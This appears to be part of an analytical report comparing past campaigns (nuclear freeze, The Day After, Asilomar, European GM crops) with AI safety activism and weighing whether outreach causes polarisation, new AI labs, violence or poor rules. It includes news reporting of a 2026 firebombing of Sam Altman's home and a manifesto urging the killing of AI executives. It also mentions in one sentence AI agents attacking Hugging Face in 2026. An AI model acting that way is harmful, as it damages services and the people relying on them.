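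A later campaign won an international agreement, but on a narrower question. From 1954, scientists warned that fallout from bomb tests was contaminating pastures, mothers' milk and babies' teeth. According to Boyer, public fear was crucial to the pressure that led to the 1963 treaty, in which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain promised to test only underground. The Cuban missile crisis had also frightened the leaders of both superpowers the year before. The treaty removed the harm that parents had complained about, but the arms race continued.

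### The nuclear freeze

In April 1980 Randall Forsberg, an arms control researcher, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Activists in western Massachusetts put the idea to a local vote that November. It passed in 30 of the 33 communities there that Ronald Reagan won the same day, according to Maar's *A Force to be Reckoned With*.

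Reagan's arms build-up and his officials' talk of fighting a nuclear war then gave the movement a national audience. In a Newsweek poll in March 1982, 60 per cent favoured a freeze, although 43 per cent had not heard of the campaign. If both figures cover the whole sample, some people must have favoured a freeze without having heard of the campaign. On 12 June, hundreds of thousands of people, perhaps a million, marched in New York in what Maar calls the largest political demonstration in American history.

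The movement's record in votes was mixed:

| Date | Who voted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| August 1982 | House | Chose a weaker resolution over the freeze, 204–202 |
| November 1982 | Voters in nine states | Approved the freeze in eight |
| December 1982 | Congress | Withheld money to produce the MX, a new ten-warhead missile |
| May 1983 | House | Endorsed an amended freeze, 278–149 |
| May 1983 | Congress | Released money to test the MX |
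| October 1983 | Senate | Set the freeze aside, 58–40 |

Cockburn and Ridgeway (1983), in *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan*, credit the movement with the December vote against the MX and write that no modern president had previously lost a vote on a major weapon. Much of that victory was lost five months later, when the House endorsed the freeze but also funded the MX. This supports Maar's complaint that politicians used the movement's popularity to win elections and then weakened its demand.

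White House memos show that Reagan's staff took the movement seriously. One adviser called the freeze perhaps the administration's most important national security "opportunity and challenge". Another recommended borrowing the movement's language to win over some of its supporters. In public, Reagan sympathised with people who feared nuclear war but said that only he had all the facts needed to prevent one. In March 1983 he announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, or "Star Wars", a plan to shoot down incoming missiles. Boyer and Maar both think the plan, which offered frightened voters protection without an agreement with Moscow, took the momentum away from the freeze. The Democrats put the freeze in their 1984 platform, but Reagan won 49 states in that year's election.

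### Did the movement change Reagan's policy?

In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate their intermediate-range missiles. "We didn't listen to the nuclear freeze crowd," George Bush said in 1992, crediting "peace through strength". Wittner replies in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament* that Soviet leaders, including Mikhail Gorbachev, denied that American military power had intimidated them. Other historians emphasise that Reagan himself hated nuclear weapons, which would make the antinuclear marches less important.

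The strongest evidence of public influence concerns the start of arms talks. Talks on missiles in Europe began in November 1981, and Wittner's *The Surprising Effect of the Nuclear Freeze Movement* attributes them to pressure from West European leaders. The New Leader's *Nuclear Arms Control*, written during the freeze debate, likewise says that antinuclear feeling in Europe forced an early start. The American campaign had not yet reached its full size, so European protesters deserve more of the credit.

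Reagan first offered to cancel new American missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped all of its own. According to Maar, most observers thought he had designed the offer to be refused. Gorbachev later accepted much the same terms. If public pressure led Reagan to make the offer, it helped to produce a treaty six years later, but only because the Soviet Union by then had a leader willing to sign. History News Network's *Did Reagan's Military Build-Up Really Lead to Victory in the Cold War?* records Gorbachev saying that his thinking had absorbed the demands of antiwar organisations. He had reasons to flatter peace movements when explaining his motives, but Soviet citizens had no freeze campaign that could have forced him to say this.

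*Efficacy of AI Activism* offers personal guesses that protest had 20 to 40 per cent of the influence on Reagan's change of direction and 5 to 15 per cent of the influence on the treaties that followed. The lower figure for the treaties makes sense because the marches could make Reagan want to appear reasonable, but a treaty also required Soviet agreement.

### "The Day After"

On 20 November 1983 the ABC network broadcast *The Day After*, a film about a nuclear attack on Kansas. *Remember! It's Only a Movie!* (Overpeck, 2012) reports that about 100 million people watched and that 62 per cent of the television sets in use were tuned to the film. No advertisement about AI has received nearly as much attention.

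Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, surveyed random national samples by telephone before and after the film *The Day After* aired, all on the same evening. Many people had expected the film to turn the public against the arms race. The researchers found little change in attitudes, a result they called "unexpected" in their subtitle.

Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, surveyed people two weeks before the film and again afterwards, asking how much nuclear war was on their minds and whether they thought their own political actions could help prevent one. They disputed the impression left by opinion polls that the film had hardly affected its viewers. The two studies are compatible, because a film can make people think more about a danger without changing which policy they prefer. However, the second study had a longer gap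 between surveys, so other news could have affected the answers, such as the West German parliament's vote two days after the broadcast to accept new American missiles.

The film may have mattered more for its effect on Reagan, who saw it at Camp David a month before it aired and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". Craig (2023), in *The Day After*, argues that the events of that autumn, including the film, led Reagan to sharply reverse his rhetoric and policy. The film's effect can't be isolated, because the same autumn a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner and a NATO exercise alarmed Moscow. Reagan concluded in the diary entry, quoted in Mental Floss' *When The Day After Terrorized 100 Million Viewers*, that the country must do everything it could to have a deterrent and to prevent a nuclear war, a view that was also compatible with supporting the arms build-up.

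### Asilomar

Biologists dealt with recombinant DNA very differently. On 24 February 1975, about 150 people met at Asilomar in California to decide how research could safely resume after a voluntary pause. According to Cobb (2025) in *Money and murder*, most were American scientists, and the others included representatives of companies and government agencies and 16 journalists. The public had no part in the meeting, though they could read about it.

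The organisers of the Asilomar meeting kept its agenda narrow. They excluded biological warfare because they expected it to provoke alarmist overreactions, according to South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025). The reason they gave was that a 1972 treaty already covered it. The Soviet Union had signed that treaty, but it sent three scientists to Asilomar while planning secret weapons work with the same techniques. The historian Charles Weiner, quoted by GMWatch (2025), a group critical of genetic engineering, says the meeting dealt with "the means, not the ends" and also left out the genetic alteration of humans.

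The meeting succeeded partly because its agenda was narrow. In four days the participants agreed on advice that became the basis of the NIH guidelines. Admirers credit the scientists with noticing a danger early, stopping work voluntarily and regulating themselves. No known epidemic has come from the research, but that does not prove the rules prevented one. The danger may have been smaller than the scientists feared, and the NIH began to relax its guidelines within a few years.

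A critique on the Center for Genetics and Society's website objects to using Asilomar as a model. It grants that self-regulation may win the public's acquiescence, but Asilomar's admirers also claim that it secures trust, and a lack of objection does not show trust. Cambridge's citizens' board found little to change in the scientists' rules, which suggests that the experts had done their narrow task well but does not excuse them for leaving out other subjects.

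The experts also faced outside pressure. Lawyers at the meeting warned them that they could be liable if a laboratory worker fell ill. Katja Grace's case study for MIRI lists the risks of liability and future legislation among the possible influences on the conference. If those risks encouraged the participants to agree, their agreement depended partly on the prospect that courts and voters might otherwise step in.

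### Modified crops in Europe

Opponents of genetically modified crops in Europe won more than the freeze movement did. Modified soya from the United States began arriving in 1996. Environmental groups protested, activists tore up test fields, and by 1999 large British supermarkets were removing modified ingredients from their own-brand products. That June, several European governments said they would block new approvals, and there were no new approvals until 2004. Farmers in the European Union have since grown only one modified crop on any lasting scale, an insect-resistant maize.

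Most scientific bodies did not share the protesters' view of the risk. In 2010 the European Commission summarised 130 research projects and concluded that genetically modified organisms were not inherently riskier than conventionally bred plants. The case shows that a campaign can stop a profitable technology, but not that stopping it was justified.

It helped campaigners against genetically modified crops that Europeans had a recent reason to distrust experts on food. In March 1996, after years of official assurances that beef was safe, the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected beef. It also helped that shoppers gained nothing obvious from the new crops and supermarkets could drop them cheaply. Refusal went less far where it would have been expensive, and European farmers still feed their animals imported modified soya.

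### Why these cases are poor guides to AI

*Go Mobilize* uses the European protests against genetically modified crops to ask whether campaigners could bring about a US-led pause in AI. The paper uses this case because the crops, like AI, promised large profits to powerful companies and had caused no dramatic accident that showed their potential for large-scale harm. The second similarity has weakened since AI agents attacked Hugging Face in 2026. The consequences of refusal also differ greatly. Europe could reject a few crops while others grew them, but a country that stops developing advanced AI gives up a technology that its government may consider essential to its economy and defence, and it remains exposed to systems built elsewhere.

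*Efficacy of AI Activism* is also pessimistic, because few members of the political elite supported a pause. It argues that protests could more plausibly widen the range of acceptable opinion than bring about a pause. Its assessment of elite support now needs revising, since Senator Sanders and Representative Casar have proposed a pause and several chief executives favour a slower pace, though most of Congress has not joined them.

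The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists recommends the antinuclear movement as a model for campaigners against autonomous weapons. The comparison is weaker for superintelligence. Hiroshima had shown everyone what an atomic bomb does, and governments owned the weapons, so voters knew whom to blame. American satellites could also count Soviet missile silos. Private companies, by contrast, train AI models in data centres that also do ordinary work, and satellite images cannot show which work is under way.

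The 1975 Asilomar meeting would be hard to repeat, even for biologists. *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, reports that participants at a fiftieth-anniversary meeting in 2025 had interests too varied for a single focused discussion like the original. After the 1975 meeting, the NIH could enforce its rules by withholding grants. The largest AI developers pay for their own work, so an agreement among their scientists would bind nobody unless the companies or a government enforced it.

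## Whether outreach can do harm

The atomic scientists' warnings may have made some Americans want more bombs, and a campaign about AI could also do harm. Critics fear that it will divide the political parties, attract people who want to build dangerous systems, provoke violence, or push governments to adopt the wrong rules.

### Dividing the parties

*Should AI safety be a mass movement?* warns that if voters split into camps for and against AI safety, campaigners could find it harder to work with the party that rejected the cause. The party that adopted it would fit AI policy into its existing ideology and might neglect dangers that did not suit it. Debate would also become less rational, because it is harder to speak carefully to millions of people than to a few officials. A split would especially hurt campaigners who want a treaty, since the US Senate needs a two-thirds majority to approve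 one.

The most detailed study of how such a split begins, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff's *How New Issues Become Polarized*, covers the years before ChatGPT. It combined a survey of state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 with case studies of AI laws in Idaho, Illinois and Colorado. Sixty-five per cent of the legislators preferred regulating AI immediately to waiting, with no significant difference between the parties. AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern for 76 per cent of Democrats and 70 per cent of Republicans. The parties disagreed more about means, with 67 per cent of Democrats but only 38 per cent of Republicans favouring formal government regulation.

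Only 129 of the 7,355 legislators who were emailed took part in the survey, about 2 per cent, and those who did may have been unusually interested in AI. About 43 of the participants were Democrats, so the survey could easily have missed a real 10-point gap between the parties.

The study names four things that can trigger partisan division:

- **The definition of the problem.** Both parties worried about privacy and secrecy, but they divided when debate turned to racial bias.
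- **The policy tool.** Rules that only required companies to inform people won wide support, while heavier duties lost Republican votes.
- **The people who take part.** Republicans gave much more weight to companies than Democrats did, but both parties were willing to consult academics on specific questions.
- **The existing policy field.** The parties already disagreed about policing, and 51 per cent of Democrats but 18 per cent of Republicans thought the risks of police use of AI outweighed the benefits. They hardly differed on self-driving cars.

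The votes on the laws fit this pattern:

| Law | Main requirement | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019 | Public access to records about software that assesses defendants before trial | Unanimous |
| Illinois, 2019 | Notice and consent when AI reviews a job interview video | Bipartisan |
| Illinois, 2021 | Some employers that use AI in hiring must report applicants' race | Some Republicans opposed |
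| Colorado, 2021 | Insurers must test their own systems for discrimination | Party line |
| Colorado, 2022 | A pause on new facial recognition systems for police and schools | Republicans divided |

In Idaho, supporters first argued that the software could be racially biased. Opponents replied that this was a theoretical problem, so the sponsor, a Republican, talked instead about the need to see inside the "black box". The legislature then dropped a requirement that the software be free from bias, and the bill passed unanimously.

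Jacobson and colleagues conclude that legislators cooperate more easily on a problem that seems new than on one that reminds them of an old quarrel. By that reasoning, a warning about losing control of AI might divide the parties less than a warning about bias. But a ban on superintelligence is a much more drastic measure than any of the laws they studied, and the study did not test messages about extinction. It also looked only at bills that passed, so it cannot show how often partisan conflict prevented a bill from passing.

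Lobbyists and party leaders can set off any of the four triggers without a public campaign, in committee meetings that voters don't follow. Some of the later signs of division came from senior politicians. According to the study, Vice President Vance said at a 2025 summit in Paris that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety.

In the disputes over AI legislation in 2025 and 2026, Republicans disagreed with each other at least as visibly as they did with Democrats. Republicans helped to defeat the moratorium on state AI laws, and the White House opposed a Republican's safety bill in Utah. The FRONTIER Act has an author from each party, and polls find that majorities in both parties think AI is developing too fast.

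A ban on superintelligence is closer to becoming a partisan cause. Bernie Sanders and a Democratic congressman introduced the bill to ban it, and President Trump opposes such restrictions. Democrats also gained from criticising data centres in November, so they have a reason to treat AI as their issue. Polarisation is therefore a serious danger, but there is little evidence so far that public outreach causes it. Campaigners can lower the risk by recruiting conservatives early, as the Future of Life Institute did when it gathered signatures from people like Glenn Beck.

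### Attracting builders

People who hear a warning that AI could become powerful enough to destroy humanity also learn that such AI could make its owners rich or a country dominant. Someone who believes the technology is coming anyway may decide to build it before a less careful rival does.

OpenAI is the main example. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a bestseller about the dangers of machines more capable than people. Transformer says that it partly motivated OpenAI's founding. Public statements and an email by two of the founders support this:

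1. In August 2014, Elon Musk recommended the book on Twitter and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons.
2. In February 2015, Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He called Bostrom's book the best thing he had seen on the subject.
3. In May 2015, Altman told Musk in an email that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first.
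4. In December 2015, Musk, Altman and others announced OpenAI.

The founders had clearly read the warning and taken it seriously, but they might have started a laboratory without it. In early 2014, Google had bought DeepMind, then the leading company in the field, and Altman's email shows he was worried about Google's lead.

Eliezer Yudkowsky gave similar warnings to Bostrom's. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate artificial general intelligence and had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have said this partly to provoke Yudkowsky, one of his harshest critics, but DeepMind's founders did meet Peter Thiel, one of their first investors, through the conference that Yudkowsky's institute ran.

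Bostrom's book was a bestseller, but it affected OpenAI through a few readers with money and connections. Most people who bought it could not have founded an AI company. The inside strategy carries the same risk, because it targets people who can act on what they hear. In 1939 Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein privately warned President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb, and the American government began funding its own research.

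Whether a warning encourages people to build AI also depends on what it implies about their chances of doing so safely. A reader of Bostrom could conclude that a careful developer might succeed where a reckless one would fail. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their 2025 book that nobody could build superintelligence safely with anything like today's methods, which gives a reader who accepts the argument no reason to start an AI company.

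The history is good evidence that warnings can attract people to build AI, but it is a weak reason to avoid mass outreach now that companies themselves advertise how powerful their systems are. Governments are a greater concern, since an official who hears that AI will decide the next war may want to fund it rather than restrain it. This risk is greater with private briefings than with advertisements aimed at voters.

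### The attack on Sam Altman's home

At about 4 a.m. on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco and set an outer gate on fire, according to Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026). Nobody was injured. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters.

HSToday's *Texas Man Charged in Molotov Cocktail Attack on CEO Sam Altman's Home* (2026) reproduces the government's summary of the federal complaint. Prosecutors allege that Moreno-Gama travelled to San Francisco to kill Altman, tried to break the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair, and said he had come to burn the building and kill anyone inside. Officers reported finding incendiary devices, kerosene and a document called "Your Last Warning", which advocated killing AI executives and investors, listed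 names and addresses, and contained an appeal for others to join him.

The man accused of attacking Sam Altman's home had warned in his writings of humanity's "impending extinction", according to WTOP News' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty* (2026). eWeek's *Sam Altman Attack Suspect Warned AI Could 'Lead to Human Extinction'* reports that his posts grew more urgent until he wrote that it was "time to actually act".

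In May Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty to state charges including attempted murder, and he also faces federal charges. His lawyer says that he had publicly supported peaceful measures and acted during a mental health crisis. San Francisco's district attorney calls the incident a targeted attack. In July the lawyer said Moreno-Gama had been suffering from acute psychosis, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026), and a judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August. The two accounts could both be true, because a person with psychosis can still plan an attack and give a political reason for it.

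Moreno-Gama had posted on PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI condemned all violence in its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) and said that he had posted 34 messages in about two years. None explicitly called for violence, though moderators warned him about an ambiguous one. He had never held a role in the group or attended its events. Goldman (2026) describes in *Pause AI and Stop AI* how the attack nevertheless brought unwelcome attention to peaceful campaigners.

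Some people in Silicon Valley accused AI's critics of inspiring political violence, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026). Their fear has some logic, because someone certain that a company will kill everyone may come to think that killing its chief executive is the lesser evil. Altman wrote that he had underestimated "the power of words and narratives", according to SFist's *Young Man Who Allegedly Came From Texas to Kill Sam Altman* (2026). But he also called fear of AI justified and welcomed good-faith criticism.

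Careless language makes this danger worse. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with John Sherman, its director of public engagement, about two weeks after hiring him. Clips had surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the companies' labs. Transformer reports that he regretted the wording and said he had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut the work down.

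PauseAI draws the opposite lesson from the attack, arguing that frightened people look for something to do and, without a peaceful movement to join, will act alone with nobody to urge restraint. Transformer similarly points out that decades of dire warnings about the climate have not led to the violence against oil executives that one might expect if such warnings reliably radicalised people.

An earlier case complicates this argument. In November 2025 the protest group Stop AI announced that one of its activists was missing and might be a danger to himself or others. In its statement, included in *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*, the group said it knew of no specific threat but had alerted the security staff of large AI companies. PauseAI US referred to a report that someone associated with Stop AI had threatened OpenAI employees. Belonging to a movement evidently does not guarantee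 that someone stays calm. But the man's colleagues noticed that something was wrong and raised the alarm, and a person who acts alone may have nobody to do that.

One attack is very weak evidence for either interpretation. Suppose alarming messages either have no effect on the yearly chance of such an attack or double it from 10 to 20 per cent. Someone who thought these possibilities equally likely before an attack should favour the second by only two to one afterwards. News reports also cannot show how many angry people a movement has calmed. Days after the attack, Axios' *Sam Altman home attacks spark concern over AI-motivated violence* (2026) found no clear trend of violence related to AI.

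Hostility to AI executives also has sources other than fear of extinction. Transformer reports that people working on AI safety quickly condemned the attack, while many social media users with no obvious connection to the field celebrated it. Some users had reacted the same way to the killing of a health insurance executive in December 2024. Their anger seemed to be more about wealth and power than about superintelligence.

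Violence is the most serious of the alleged harms for the people it threatens. Frightening messages plausibly contribute to it and organised politics plausibly reduces it, because a campaign can make more people desperate but also give most of them something lawful to do. Campaigners can describe the danger honestly without violent metaphors or personal attacks. If they stayed silent, the idea of extinction would still be part of public debate, because the heads of the largest AI companies have signed a statement about it.

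### Rules that miss the gravest risks

Public anger may lead to rules on things people can see, such as data centres, but not on the most advanced AI systems. Anton Leicht worries that a broad movement would make this worse, because the demands that attract supporters are not always good policy.

Alex McCoy of Humans First replies, in Transformer, that Congress will deal with AI one way or another, and that whoever organises will shape the result. If people who fear superintelligence stay away, McCoy argues, lawmakers will still write rules about children and data centres, but nobody will ask them to do more.

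The state laws that Jacobson and colleagues studied suggest that lawmaking out of public view can also fail to address the problem at hand. Illinois's first law on AI in hiring left its House committee without debate or witnesses. It required employers only to notify applicants and get their consent, and one Democrat argued that this might give them cover to use AI without preventing discrimination. In Idaho, the trade association for bail insurers helped draft the bill. The insurers had their own reasons for wanting it, since the software could lead judges to release more people without bail and so threatened their business. Public access to the records may still have been good policy.

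A weak law can also lead to a stronger one. Illinois lawmakers took up AI in hiring again two years later and added a requirement to report applicants' race, though with less Republican support. Jacobson and colleagues warn that early agreement may be a "pseudo-consensus", in which one party sees a mild rule as a first step while the other hopes no further rules will follow.

There is good evidence that public anger has produced more rules on data centres than on superintelligence, but much less evidence that the data-centre rules prevented rules on superintelligence. Congress did not pass strict safety laws when few voters cared about AI. The danger of misdirected policy is therefore a good reason for campaigners to say exactly which rules they want, since a campaign that only makes people angry at AI companies leaves politicians free to choose the easiest response.

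### When predictions fail

Experts can also lose credibility by being wrong in public. If people hear for years that AI may soon kill everyone, but instead get useful products along with more fraud and lost jobs, they may stop listening just as the danger becomes acute.

Even an accurate forecast carries this risk. If the chance of extinction within ten years is 10 per cent, a forecaster who says so will seem to have raised a false alarm nine times out of ten, and in the remaining case nobody will survive to see that the warning was justified. If people prevent a disaster, the warning may look just as foolish afterwards.

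Weather warnings provide some evidence that false alarms can do harm. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that tornadoes in the United States caused more deaths and injuries in areas with higher rates of false alarms. False alarms about AI may do less harm, because a tornado warning expires within hours, while people can watch AI systems become more capable every year. In 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its text generator GPT-2 for fear of misuse, then released it after finding no strong evidence of any. Critics have mocked the episode ever since, but later warnings still reached a huge audience.

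The risk is greatest for campaigners who name a year or present a high probability as settled. Campaigners can instead say that dangerous systems could arrive soon or take decades, and that preparation will take time in either case. That message would not be proved wrong if nothing happened by 2030. It may attract less attention, but campaigners who expect to need public support for many years should accept that.

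### The costs of saying nothing

Staying silent also does harm, some of it similar to what people fear from outreach. Transformer argues that the AI safety field's habit of working privately left a vacuum that industry lobbyists, populist politicians and radicalised individuals are now filling. Voters will hear about AI anyway, and companies and politicians have their own motives for what they tell the public.

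Populists sometimes take the gravest risks seriously. In February 2026 Soares and Yudkowsky met Sanders at MIRI's offices, and seven months later he announced a bill to ban superintelligence. They may not have persuaded him, but the meeting shows that experts can talk to politicians with a mass following instead of leaving them to work out the subject alone.

Private influence can also damage experts' credibility. In a survey about two years before Transformer's article, 17 prominent AI safety experts discussed their community's mistakes, and their main complaints were that it argued too theoretically and was too insular. One of them, the researcher Richard Ngo, thought it relied too much on fundraising and back-room deals. He pointed out that outsiders find it hard to trust the stated motives of people whose actions have the same results as deliberately seeking power. The venture capitalist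 Marc Andreessen has dismissed efforts to communicate AI risk as "propaganda" paid for with "unaccountable dark money", a charge that is easier to believe about people who work in private.

Experts who stay out of public debates also leave their opponents unanswered. When Colorado considered a facial recognition bill in 2022, six academics supported it and only two witnesses, both from industry, opposed it. No academics had testified the year before on another bill, which set insurers against civil rights and consumer groups and split the legislature along party lines. The bills differed in other ways, so the academics may not explain the contrast. But Jacobson and colleagues report that AI developers have since become better organised lobbyists, so a bill like the 2022 one would probably face more than two opponents today.
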